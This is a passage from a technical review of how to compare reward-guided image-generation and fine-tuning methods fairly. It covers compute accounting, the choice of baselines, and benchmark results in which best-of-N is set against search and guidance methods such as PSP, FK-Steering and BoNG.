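The errors are for a medium noise level. Each of the three rows counts as one query, although the first takes almost 11 times as long as the last. In five minutes on one GPU, the 20-step version could run 16 guided steps and reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.72. The one-step version could run 64 and reached 7.27, even though its estimates were less accurate.

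NRE is the natural unit when reward calls are the scarce resource, as they are when a commercial model charges for each judgement. In another of Yeh and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from a person who looked at 16 images at each step and picked a favourite, so the person's time mattered much more than the generator's.

### Adding up the whole cost

A simple way to include the reward model in the compute count is to add its calls to the generator's passes. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts each generated token and each verification as one evaluation. The paper's timings partly support this count, since the verifier took a negligible share of the time. But turning tokens into pixels, which the count omits, took most of the time in two of the three search methods. Adding the counts also assumes that one reward call takes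 as much compute as generating one token.

It is safer to multiply each count by its own unit cost before adding:

cost = generator passes × cost per pass
+ backward passes × cost per backward pass
+ reward calls × cost per call.

The compute counted for each call to the reward model should include decoding the image to pixels if the reward model needs pixels. Compute can be measured in seconds, FLOPs or money.

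Suppose a generator pass takes 0.1 seconds and an image takes 50 passes. Method A generates 8 images and scores each once. Method B runs 4 candidates and scores each 10 times during denoising. Neither uses backward passes.

| Method | Generator passes | Reward calls | Total time, 0.8-second reward model | Total time, 0.02-second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 46.4 s | 40.2 s |
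| B | 200 | 40 | 52.0 s | 20.8 s |

Method B uses half the NFE of method A. With the fast reward model, B also takes about half the time, but with the slow one it takes longer than A. A's generator passes take 20 seconds longer than B's, and B makes 32 more reward calls than A, so the two methods take the same time when a reward call takes 20/32 = 0.625 seconds, or as long as 6.25 generator passes.

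Real reward models fall on both sides of that line. Riise and colleagues timed four of them on images from Infinity, which takes about 800 milliseconds per image, or 62 per pass on average:

| Reward model | Time per image | Equivalent generator passes | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 14 ms | 0.2 | 1.6 GB |
| Aesthetic Score | 19 ms | 0.3 | 1.6 GB |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 0.4 | 1.7 GB |
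| LLaVA-OneVision | 500 ms | 8.1 | 15.3 GB |

LLaVA-OneVision is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and checking an image with it takes more than 60% as long as generating one. Switching from ImageReward to LLaVA-OneVision could therefore reverse the order of two methods like A and B without changing either method's NFE.

The reward model's share of compute is largest when the generator needs only one pass. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, note that most studies count generator passes and leave out the verifier's compute. They timed SANA-Sprint, a one-pass generator, with a small multimodal language model as the verifier. Generating and scoring one candidate took 277 milliseconds. A verifier that read the generator's compressed output directly cut this to 138 milliseconds, so half of the original time was spent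 decoding the image to pixels and encoding it again for the verifier. NFE doesn't capture this difference because it is 1 in both cases.

The paper's own verifier, VHS, reads the generator's internal state partway through the pass. It takes 102 milliseconds per candidate, a saving of 63%. The saving on a whole run is smaller because every run with VHS takes about 160 more milliseconds, presumably to finish and decode the winner. Best-of-2 takes 363 milliseconds instead of 554 (34% less), and best-of-6 takes 767 instead of 1,662 (54% less).

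A faster verifier allows more candidates in the same time, but it still has to rank them well. With 1,100 milliseconds per prompt, the standard verifier allowed 4 candidates and reached 78.8% on GenEval, while VHS allowed 9 and reached 80.5%. The verifier that read the compressed output allowed 7 but reached only 74.7%. However, GenEval isn't a held-out judge for VHS, because Bucciarelli and colleagues trained VHS on GenEval's verdicts.

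These timings don't apply to other generators. With PixArt-α, the verifier that processed the compressed output took 165 milliseconds, longer than the standard verifier's 145, because this generator compresses its images less, which leaves the verifier more data to process.

### Backward passes

Gradient guidance needs backward passes, which compute how a small change to the input would change the reward. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and the GPU has to store intermediate results until the backward pass finishes. NFE doesn't include this extra arithmetic or memory. In Kim and colleagues' timings, the gradient-guidance method took about eight times as long as unguided generation.

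The compute a method needs also depends on the reward. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, DOODL, which sends gradients back through the whole denoising process, took 18 minutes with Aesthetic Score and 1.1 hours with PickScore. An ordinary sample took 5 seconds.

In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found a large compute saving that NFE would not measure. They worked with language models that start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens gradually. Ordinary guidance fills in one token at a time, and each token takes one generator pass plus a forward and a backward pass through the reward model. FastGuide computes the reward gradient once for a group of tokens, then updates the generator's predictions after each token with a partial pass, which takes less compute than a full one.

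For a group of four tokens, ordinary guidance takes four full generator passes and four gradient computations. FastGuide takes one full pass, three partial passes and one gradient computation. The two methods have the same NFE if partial passes count as passes, but FastGuide was up to 4.4 times as fast with similar reward scores.

### FLOPs, time and memory

FLOPs measure the generator, decoder and reward model on one scale that doesn't depend on the hardware. But they miss work that takes time without much arithmetic. For example, *Flash-BoN* stores its drafts in ordinary memory and copies the chosen one back to the GPU. Language models also spend much of their time fetching weights from memory while the arithmetic units sit idle.

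Wall-clock time includes these delays, and it is what users notice. But it also depends on the GPU, the batch size and the quality of the code, so a better implementation can look like a better algorithm. Careful timing helps. Bucciarelli and colleagues warmed up the system first and averaged 10 runs. *Flash-BoN* ran every method on the same type of GPU and timed everything from generation to data transfer.

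Elapsed time also doesn't show how many machines were used. Suppose methods A and B each have eight GPUs, all with a copy of the generator and the 0.8-second reward model. Method A puts one image on each GPU and finishes in 5.8 seconds. Method B has only four candidates and stops each one ten times to score it, so it takes 13 seconds and leaves four GPUs idle. On one GPU, B took 12% longer than A, but on eight it takes more than twice as long. With the 0.02-second reward model, A takes 5.0 seconds and B takes 5.2, so B no longer saves the user any time, although it still does half the work. Papers need to report both total GPU time, which matters to a company paying for GPUs, and elapsed time, which matters to someone waiting for a picture.

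Peak memory determines whether a method can run at all on a given card. In Bucciarelli and colleagues' tests, best-of-6 needed 22.2 GB with the standard verifier and 12.6 GB with VHS. On a 16 GB card, only the VHS version would run without changes such as smaller batches.

### Choosing what to compare with

A comparison at equal compute can still be poor if the baseline is badly chosen. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) address this carefully in *There Is No Free Loop*, a study of language models. A loop sends each token through some of the model's layers a second time. Repeating m of N layers multiplies the compute per token by (N + m)/N, so repeating 6 of 24 layers takes 1.25 times as much compute per token.

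Each looped model is compared with two baselines, in a fixed order. The first is its twin, the same model trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the loop. The twin uses less compute to run, so if the looped model can't beat it, the extra compute is wasted. The second is the best result an unlooped model can achieve using no more compute than the looped model. Candidates include the twin, with answer-length limits from half to twice the default, and a larger model where one is available. The extra compute is justified only if the looped model beats both baselines.

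For reward-guided generation, the first baseline would be the same generator, sampler and number of candidates without guidance. Beating it shows that the guidance has an effect. The second would be the best use of the same compute without guidance, such as drawing more images, taking more denoising steps, or using a better reward model or a larger generator. For example, if guidance doubles the compute for each of four candidates, best-of-4 is a fair first baseline, but the second should include best-of-8.

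Any improvement that costs nothing has to go to both sides. Small language models often run out of tokens before they finish an answer. Budget forcing, a rule that ends the reasoning in time to write an answer, fixes much of this for free. Sukthanker and Cameron measured its effect on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, averaging accuracy over two mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Without budget forcing | With budget forcing |
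|---|---|---|
| Twin | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| Looped | 48.2% | 56.5% |

The looped model beats its twin by 2.3 points when both use budget forcing. It would seem to lose by 6.0 points if only the twin used budget forcing, and to win by 12.6 if only the looped model did. A better prompt template or sampler could distort an image comparison in the same way if only one method used it.

Taking the best of several baselines slightly favours the baseline, because of the winner's curse. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the baseline on one set of prompts and comparing the methods on another.

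The choice of unit matters for the second baseline too. An unlooped model with 4 billion parameters scored 83%, against 48% for the looped 0.8-billion model. It took only 1.4 times as long per token but needed about five times the memory. The larger model is clearly the better choice on a server, but it may not fit on a phone.

### Curves instead of single points

A comparison at one budget may not hold at another, so running each method at several budgets and plotting quality against compute is more informative. This also removes the need to match compute exactly. Sukthanker and Cameron's looped model used 1.20 times the compute of its twin at the default settings, and the twin may not have a setting that uses exactly that much. They ran both models at four limits on answer length and compared the curves. At 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model's curve was higher throughout, and at 4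 and 9 billion the two curves overlapped.

The curve for best-of-N takes little compute to produce. Riise and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and scored each image once. To estimate the result for any smaller N, they repeatedly drew N images at random from the 500 and kept the best. A held-out judge could score the same pool, which would produce that judge's curve without generating more images.

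They found that the average best score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N, so equal gains in score require multiplying the compute by the same factor each time. In a separate test, ImageReward rose from 1.41 with 54 images to 1.52 with 390. At that rate, best-of-N would need about two and a half times as many images to match a method that leads it by 0.05. This saving in compute is easier to interpret than a small difference on a reward scale. Because ImageReward also selected the images, the comparison shows the compute saved in reaching a given reward, not a given image quality.

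*Flash-BoN* summarizes each curve as the area under it divided by the longest time tested. This is the average score over all the budgets, and it depends on where the test stops. Suppose one method scores 0.6 at every budget, while another scores 0.4 up to 100 seconds and 0.7 after that. Over 300 seconds, both average 0.6. The first method has the higher average if the test stops at 200 seconds, and the second does if it continues to 600. The full curves would show that the first method is better for anyone with less than 100 seconds and the second is better for everyone else.

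## Do search and guidance methods beat best-of-N at equal compute?

Some search and guidance methods do, but most of the gains appear only on the score the method optimised. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, by Rogério Guimarães and Pietro Perona, compares best-of-N with seven other methods on three image models, using the same number of generator steps for each method. Across the 21 comparisons, the other method had a higher optimised reward than best-of-N in 12 and a higher GenEval score in only four.

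### Eight samplers on three image models

Every method had a compute multiplier of 4 and used ImageReward to search or select. The models were Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), both with 64 denoising steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a flow-matching model, with 32. Each method returned one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and the automatic scores are averages over three runs. Human raters also judged whether the images matched their prompts, but only for ordinary sampling and four of the methods.

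FK-Steering (FK stands for Feynman-Kac) runs four candidates, as best-of-4 does, but copies the good ones over the bad ones along the way. On a 64-step model, it pauses after step 12, estimates each finished image and scores the estimates. It then draws four replacements at random from the current candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(10 × the candidate's best score so far). A candidate whose best ImageReward score is 0.3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be drawn. The method resamples in the same way after steps 24, 36 and 48.

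DSearch keeps a small set of partial images, called a beam. It continues each one several times with different noise, estimates the finished image for each continuation, and keeps the continuations with the highest rewards. Over time the beam shrinks and the number of continuations per image grows. Guimarães and Perona set the beam width and tree width to 2 so that DSearch would use as much compute as the other methods.

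Progressive Seed Pruning (PSP) is their own method. It starts with eight random noises, or seeds, and never alters a path once it has begun:

1. After a quarter of the steps, it scores the estimated images and drops the worst four.
2. Halfway through, it drops two more.
3. It finishes the last two and returns the better one.

This schedule of eight, four and two candidates, which takes as many steps as four full runs, belongs to PSP and not to DSearch.

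Of the other four methods, noise trajectory search (NTS) tries variations of the noise at every step, and SVDD chooses among several continuations at every step. Rollover budget forcing (RBF) saves compute early and spends it later. BFS is a variant of FK-Steering. These are the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Method | ImageReward (optimised) | HPSv2 | GenEval | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
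| One ordinary sample | −0.159 | 0.257 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.273 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| FK-Steering | 0.640 | 0.261 | 0.531 | 0.569 |
| DSearch | 0.783 | 0.275 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| NTS | 0.485 | 0.272 | 0.478 | not tested |
| RBF | 0.670 | 0.274 | 0.520 | not tested |
| BFS | 0.820 | 0.263 | 0.564 | not tested |
| SVDD | 0.731 | 0.272 | 0.489 | not tested |
| PSP | **0.827** | **0.278** | **0.574** | **0.624** |

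DSearch scores higher than best-of-4 on ImageReward, 0.783 to 0.655, but lower on GenEval, 0.506 to 0.542. Human raters also accepted fewer of its images, 51.4% compared with 59.4% for best-of-4, a difference of about 44 images out of 553. DSearch scores slightly higher on HPSv2, so that metric wouldn't have revealed the problem, even though no method optimised it here.

RBF and SVDD also beat best-of-N on ImageReward but lose to it on GenEval. On SDXL, DSearch, RBF and FK-Steering do the same. Of the 12 cases in which a rival method beat best-of-N on ImageReward, six were losses on GenEval, two were ties and four were wins, all by PSP or BFS.

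The reversal also appeared when Guimarães and Perona repeated part of the test with HPSv2 instead of ImageReward as the reward. On both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, DSearch had the highest HPSv2 score and, of the four search methods, the lowest GenEval score.

One likely reason is that PSP and best-of-N return only images that the ordinary sampler would have made from some seed. PSP can optimise the reward no more strongly than best-of-8, because its output is always one of eight ordinary samples. DSearch repeatedly chooses among continuations, and many small choices can add up to an image that the ordinary sampler would almost never produce. DSearch can therefore optimise the reward much more strongly, but it can also exploit the reward model's mistakes more.

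PSP's success also depends on spotting good images early. The image that would finish best out of eight survives the first cut about 80% of the time, and the best of four survives the second cut about 90% of the time. Objects and layout take shape early, so the first estimates already contain most of what a prompt-matching score measures. RBF holds back compute in this phase, which may explain why it does worse than best-of-N on GenEval.

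### How secure is PSP's lead?

PSP's inventors ran this comparison, and their method won. But they did check whether the win depends on a carefully tuned schedule, and the schedules they found in a grid search on 100 separate prompts did little or no better than the default.

The rivals' results depend heavily on their settings, though. BFS here is FK-Steering with two changes: the number of copies follows the weights more closely, and selection starts gentle and becomes stricter as the estimates improve. These changes raised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 0.640 to 0.820 and GenEval from 0.531 to 0.564, which turned a loss to best-of-4 into a win. Some of the other methods that lost might also have won with as much tuning.

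PSP also takes longer than best-of-4 because it decodes and scores more images. The difference is 13% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 10% on SDXL and 5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On v1.5, best-of-N could use the extra time to draw about 4.7 images instead of 4. If its gain grows as the normal model of selection predicts, its GenEval score would rise from 0.542 to about 0.55, still below PSP's 0.574.

Memory is a bigger obstacle, because starting with eight candidates raised peak memory on SDXL from 8.3 to 13.3 GiB, even though the system decoded the images one at a time. PSP suits servers that can spread the first quarter of the run over several GPUs.

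Guimarães and Perona compared PSP with the full set of competing methods at only one budget. Across multipliers from 2 to 16, they compared it only with best-of-N, and PSP scored higher on ImageReward throughout. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5, PSP, BFS and best-of-4 all scored 0.747 on GenEval at a multiplier of 4. Human raters accepted 84.1% of PSP's images and 83.1% of best-of-4's, a difference of about six images.

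PSP isn't the best choice for every goal either. DSearch, RBF and NTS all beat it on HPSv2 when the generator is SDXL. HPSv2 also reflects how attractive an image is. Guimarães and Perona expect PSP to help less with fine detail, because the generator determines fine detail late in the run.

Varying the seed was also more useful than varying the wording of the prompt. In another experiment, the candidates shared one seed but used different rewrites of the prompt. PSP again beat best-of-4, scoring 0.533 against 0.512 on GenEval with Stable Diffusion v1.5, but best-of-4 over seeds with the original prompt scored 0.542.

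### Best-of-N Guidance and its rivals

Best-of-N Guidance (BoNG), from Kim and colleagues, pulls all candidates toward the current best one during generation. They measured both the best image and the average across all four images that a method returns. In their main table, they took the numbers for three guidance methods from an earlier paper. In an appendix, they reran everything in one codebase and added FK-Steering, which they call SMC.

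| Method | ImageReward, quoted | ImageReward, rerun | GenEval, quoted | GenEval, rerun | Time, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UG (gradient guidance) | 0.326 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 57.9 s |
| DATE (gradient guidance) | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.450 | 32.7 s |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.478 | 0.473 | 13.6 s |
| SMC | not included | 0.641 | not included | 0.517 | 8.2 s |
| BoNG | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 8.1 s |

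Quoting did little harm here. The largest change was 0.055, and the order of the quoted methods stayed the same. Leaving out SMC mattered more, because SMC beats BoNG on both scores in almost the same time. Kim and colleagues point out that SMC's four images are often near-copies of each other, which is a fair reason to prefer BoNG if someone wants four different pictures. But a reader who saw only the main table would think that BoNG also had the highest scores.

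The table also shows that gradient guidance can do badly at equal time. Drawing five ordinary images and dropping the worst takes 8.8 seconds and gives an average GenEval score of 0.453, about the same as DATE gets in 32.7 seconds. In the time UG takes, the ordinary sampler could draw about 33 images. A rough calculation with the normal model gives the best four of these an average ImageReward score of about 1, compared with 0.271 for UG.

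The two papers seem to disagree about whether FK-Steering beats best-of-N. Setting their results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and four candidates side by side suggests why:

| Setting | ImageReward, best-of-4 | ImageReward, FK-Steering | GenEval, best-of-4 | GenEval, FK-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guimarães and Perona: 64 steps, fresh noise for FK-Steering only | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.531 |
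| Kim and colleagues: 50 steps, no fresh noise | 0.682 | 0.636 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Kim and colleagues: 100 steps, fresh noise for both | 0.742 | 0.826 | 0.525 | 0.529 |

FK-Steering beats best-of-4 only when both methods use a sampler that adds fresh noise, which its copies need to diverge. The sampler and the number of steps also affect best-of-4, whose ImageReward score differs by 0.06 between the last two rows. This difference is larger than some of the gaps between methods, so a comparison that uses different samplers for different methods can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the sampler.

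For the same reason, it would be wrong to rank BoNG against PSP by their raw scores. It is better to compare each method's gain over the best-of-4 result in its own paper. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, PSP gains 0.172 on ImageReward and 0.032 on GenEval, while BoNG gains 0.152 and 0.030 in the 100-step setting. The two methods look about equally good on this model.

BoNG's gain is more fragile, however. It applies guidance only during a short window, and Kim and colleagues tested four positions for that window on the 100-step sampler:

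| Guided steps | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (best-of-4) | 0.713 | 0.532 |
| 20 to 24 | 0.753 | 0.523 |
| 40 to 44 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| 60 to 64 | 0.849 | 0.526 |
| 80 to 84 | 0.866 | 0.528 |

Guidance raised the optimised reward at all four positions, but raised GenEval at only one. Early guidance relies on poor estimates of the finished image, and late guidance can't change what is in the picture. The paper's rule is to start guidance when the correlation between estimated and final rewards reaches about 0.6, which picks the right window here.

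Changing the reward removed most of the benefit. With HPSv2 as the reward, BoNG's best image scored 0.288 on HPSv2 and 0.514 on GenEval, compared with 0.287 and 0.517 for best-of-4. With HPSv3, BoNG again scored slightly higher on the reward and slightly lower on GenEval. On FLUX.1-dev with ImageReward, BoNG scored 0.700 on GenEval against 0.696, in a single run.

### Searching for better starting noise

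The strongest result against best-of-N at a large budget comes from Ye and colleagues, who allowed each method 200 reward calls. Their method, Spectral Evolution Search (SES), uses a wavelet transform to separate the coarse patterns in the starting noise from the fine ones. It changes only the coarse patterns, because the fine ones hardly affect the image, and this leaves 1/256 as many values to search. SES draws a batch of coarse patterns, generates and scores the images, fits a normal distribution to the patterns that scored best, and draws the next batch from that distribution.

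SES beat best-of-N on all five rewards on both SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. With ImageReward, for example, it scored 1.62 against 1.54 on SDXL and 1.79 against 1.67 on FLUX.1-dev. SES needed both its evolutionary search and its restriction to the coarse part of the noise. On SDXL with Aesthetic Score, the same evolutionary search over the whole noise scored 5.96 and random search over the coarse part scored 6.28, both below the 6.35 that best-of-N scored in the main comparison.

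Best-of-N beat the other search methods in 32 of 35 comparisons in this test, much as Ma and colleagues had found that random search rivals more refined search. The rules favoured best-of-N, though, because methods such as SMC had to denoise every candidate fully before scoring it. Each column of the main results also shows the reward that the methods were optimising, so SES's lead there could partly reflect scoring errors.

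*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) also looks for good starting noise, but it reports scores that the search didn't use. The method takes a random walk through the space of noises. Each move keeps most of the current noise, adds some new noise and shifts the result toward higher estimated reward. An accept-or-reject rule keeps the walk close to the reward-tilted distribution. The noises it collects become the starting points for SMC with gradient guidance.

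They tested it with FLUX on three tasks: placing objects inside given boxes, generating a given number of objects, and making attractive images. TDS is the same SMC method with random starting points. Top-K-of-N draws many noise samples and starts from those with the highest estimated rewards.

| Task | Score | TDS | Top-K-of-N | Ψ-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Overlap (optimised) | 0.417 | 0.425 | **0.467** |
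| | Overlap, another detector | 0.402 | 0.427 | **0.471** |
| | VQAScore | 0.794 | **0.855** | 0.810 |
| Counting | Error (optimised, lower is better) | 1.804 | 1.077 | **0.850** |
| | Error, another counter (lower is better) | 5.300 | 3.675 | **2.925** |
| | VQAScore | 0.943 | **0.960** | 0.951 |
| Aesthetics | Aesthetic Score (optimised) | 6.853 | 6.879 | **7.012** |
| | ImageReward | 1.135 | 1.133 | **1.171** |
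| | VQAScore | **0.970** | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The gains on boxes and counting clearly transfer to a second detector and a second counter, which measure the same skills. They transfer less well to VQAScore, which measures how well the whole image matches the text. Ψ-Sampler has a higher VQAScore than TDS in two of the three tasks, but never the highest of all methods.

Top-K-of-N only chooses starting points for SMC, so it isn't best-of-N, and the main results don't include plain best-of-N. The methods in the table had 1,000 generator passes for the first two tasks, enough for 40 ordinary images of 25 steps each. Equal NFE also understates Ψ-Sampler's compute relative to Top-K-of-N's, since Ψ-Sampler's random walk needs a reward gradient at each move and Top-K-of-N can choose its starting points without one. Yoon and colleagues also include two gradient methods that follow a single path for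 50 steps. These did far worse on the first two tasks, but with much less compute.

### Choosing text block by block

Blockwise decoding applies the same idea to language models. It draws N versions of the next few dozen tokens rather than N whole answers, keeps the best and continues from there. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) choose between blocks with a scorer that learned to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer.

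Choosing the best of N versions of each block generates as many tokens as choosing the best of N whole answers, but it can raise the reward much further. Suppose an answer has four blocks that contribute independently and equally to a reward with variance 1. Best-of-4 over whole answers raises the reward by 1.03. Each block's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, so choosing the best of four versions adds 0.51 per block, or 2.06 in total. Best-of-N over whole answers would need about 32 samples to match that.

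This calculation is optimistic because the blocks of a real answer depend on each other, and a scorer often can't tell from an opening whether the answer will turn out well. The 2.06 is also a gain in the optimised reward. Blockwise decoding selects harder than best-of-4 for the same number of tokens, so it can exploit the scorer's errors more.

### Why gradient guidance overshoots

Even with a perfect reward model, common forms of guidance miss the reward-tilted distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi trace this to a shortcut. Exact guidance follows the gradient of

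log E[exp(λr)],

averaged over all possible endings. Practical methods average over k sampled endings instead, and k is often small. With k = 1 the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the method simply follows the gradient of λr at one possible ending.

The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the base model's outputs are normal with mean μ and variance σ (σ is the variance here, not the standard deviation), and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a. Multiplying the normal density by exp(λr) gives another normal distribution. Its mean has moved from μ toward a by the fraction

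2λσ/(1 + 2λσ),

and its variance is the old one divided by 1 + 2λσ. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that one-particle guidance instead moves the mean by

√(πλσ) × exp(−λσ) × erfi(√(λσ))

and multiplies the variance by exp(−2λσ). Here erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function that grows very fast. Putting in some values gives:

| λσ | Mean moves, exact tilt | Mean moves, one particle | Variance left, exact tilt | Variance left, one particle |
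|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Weak guidance is almost exact. At λσ = 1, the mean overshoots the point of highest reward, and the variance is less than half what it should be. At λσ = 2, nearly all the variety is gone. The reward model has no flaws in this example, so the loss of variety comes entirely from the guidance method.

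Adding particles helps slowly, because the distance between the results with k particles and with one particle grows no faster than √(log k), up to a constant. Reducing the reward strength λ while the ending is still uncertain is a correction that takes less compute. For a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, dividing λ by 1 + 2λv, where v is the current variance of the possible endings, gives exactly the right result.

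Dandapanthula and Boffi tried this damping on FLUX.1-dev with a reward for blue images. Ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. With a reward for brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture and damped guidance kept him. These individual examples illustrate the theory but don't show how often damping helps.

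Damping can't help when the good outputs lie far from where a path is heading. In another example from the paper, the base model produces two well-separated groups of outputs equally often, one centred above zero and one below. Every output below zero gets a penalty of R. Under the exact tilt, an output is above zero with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)). But guidance with any finite number of particles still produces an output above zero only half the time, because the reward is flat on both sides of zero and its gradient can't steer the sampler.

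Best-of-n does better because it compares finished outputs. At least one of n independent paths lands on the right side with probability

1 − 2^(−n),

which is 75% for two paths and 94% for four. This restores the choice between groups, but it doesn't automatically reproduce the tilt. If λR = 1, the exact tilt picks the right side 73% of the time, so four paths already select too strongly.

A paper that guides several candidates and returns the best one may therefore owe much of its gain to the final selection.

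### Is best-of-N optimal in theory?

Two theoretical papers use different measures of success and reach different conclusions about best-of-N. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the expected true reward of the chosen answer when the reward model is imperfect. They prove that best-of-N, even with an ideal N, is optimal only if the base model covers good answers very well, and that a large N leads to reward hacking. Their alternative uses rejection sampling to avoid relying too heavily on uncertain rewards, and its performance doesn't decline as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026) find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the goal is a high win rate.

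The difference comes from how each paper measures success. Expected reward depends on how much better or worse an answer is, while win rate depends only on which of two answers is better. Suppose ordinary outputs have normally distributed quality with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. One output in 1,000 is a disaster with a quality of −200, which the reward model always ranks first. Best-of-16 returns a disaster 1.6% of the time. It beats a single ordinary draw in about 93% of comparisons, but its average quality is −1.4, compared with −0.2 for a single draw.

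When the reward is accurate, there is little room to improve on best-of-N's win rate without moving further from the base model. If there are no ties, best-of-N beats a single draw with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4. The highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence is 80.4%, achieved by weighting outputs exponentially by their percentile rank. This limit doesn't account for compute, so a method such as PSP can still win by matching best-of-N at a larger N with fewer generator steps.

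## How can fine-tuned models be compared fairly with each other and with search?

To compare two training methods fairly, researchers need to give both the same base model, prompts and reward, and similar numbers of samples, GPU-hours and tuning runs. They also need to use the same rule to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to evaluate. Comparing a trained model with search requires another calculation, because most of the compute for training is used once, while search uses extra compute for every image.

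### The same starting point

Published scores often come from different base models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, tested a reinforcement learning method called TDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They compared it with methods including AlignProp, which trains a generator by backpropagating the reward's gradient. AlignProp's published results used v1.5, so they reran it on v1.4. With the published numbers, they couldn't have separated the effect of the method from that of the base model.

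Even one base model can get very different scores in different papers. Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, set their own training method beside three others that had also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the numbers in each paper. These are the ImageReward scores:

| Method | Base model | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| SSPO | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| LPO | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
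| SPIN-Diffusion | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.20 |

SPIN-Diffusion has the highest final score but the smallest gain over the base model. The base model's score varies by 1.08 between papers, which is more than any method gained. Lee and Ye think the papers used validation prompts of different difficulty. Subtracting the base score doesn't correct for this, because there is more room to improve on prompts where the base model does badly. Running every model on the same prompts would solve the problem, but the weights of SSPO and SPIN-Diffusion weren't public.

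The choice of reward and prompts can also favour a whole family of methods. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Score Matching* that earlier papers tested several gradient-based training methods only on aesthetic rewards, or on prompts that required little of an image's content. When they trained the same methods on GenEval's training prompts with HPSv2.1 as the reward, performance dropped sharply.

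### Samples, updates and GPU-hours

For *TreeGRPO*, Ding and Ye (2025) retrained three earlier methods themselves, which is better than quoting old numbers. GRPO normally generates every image in a group from scratch. TreeGRPO starts from one noise sample and splits each path into three at three consecutive steps, which gives 27 images with shared beginnings. TreeGRPO and the three earlier methods were each used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 250 epochs with the same prompts, batch size and learning rate, and with 10 denoising steps per image.

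| Method | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 (optimised) | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.2725 | 0.887 | 5.95 | 0.400 |
| DDPO | 166.1 | 0.2758 | 1.007 | 5.95 | 0.390 |
| DanceGRPO | 173.5 | 0.3556 | **1.367** | 6.31 | 0.377 |
| MixGRPO | 145.4 | 0.3649 | 1.226 | 6.43 | 0.361 |
| TreeGRPO | **72.0** | **0.3735** | 1.329 | **6.51** | 0.370 |

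TreeGRPO reached the highest reward in less than half the time per iteration. Results on the held-out scorers are less clear, since DanceGRPO scored highest on ImageReward and every method lowered CLIPScore.

Ding and Ye describe the methods as having the same budget of 10 NFE, which fixes the number of steps between noise and a finished image but not the number of images each method generates per prompt. They state that number only for TreeGRPO. Their tests of other tree shapes, all with 10 steps, show how much it matters. Single trees that produced between 8 and 64 images took between 39 and 126 seconds per iteration, and their HPSv2.1 scores ranged from 0.327 to 0.382. A tree with 16 images scored 0.354, about the same as DanceGRPO, in a third of the time.

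Nor does the figure of 10 include the saving from shared steps. If the splits come at the first three steps, 27 images take

1 + 3 + 9 + 7 × 27 = 202 passes,

compared with 270 for 27 separate images. At equal GPU-hours TreeGRPO's lead would probably be larger, because DanceGRPO could finish only about 104 iterations in the time that TreeGRPO takes for 250.

Two methods can also use the same samples but update the model at different rates. TDPO makes 100 updates per epoch, while the original DDPO makes 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran DDPO at both rates. With 100 updates, DDPO raised the reward faster for the same number of reward calls, but it also over-optimised more, as measured by other scorers. Without this extra run, readers couldn't rule out that TDPO learned faster only because it updated more often.

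### Tuning effort

A learning rate that suits one method may be poor for another, so identical settings don't give each method an equal chance. Ding and Ye tried four rules for where TreeGRPO's tree should branch, and their main results use the rule with the highest HPSv2.1 score. The four scores run from 0.3576 to 0.3735. Two are below MixGRPO's 0.3649 and a third is only 0.0003 above it, so TreeGRPO's lead on the reward depends on the branching rule, though its lead on speed is much too large to depend on it.

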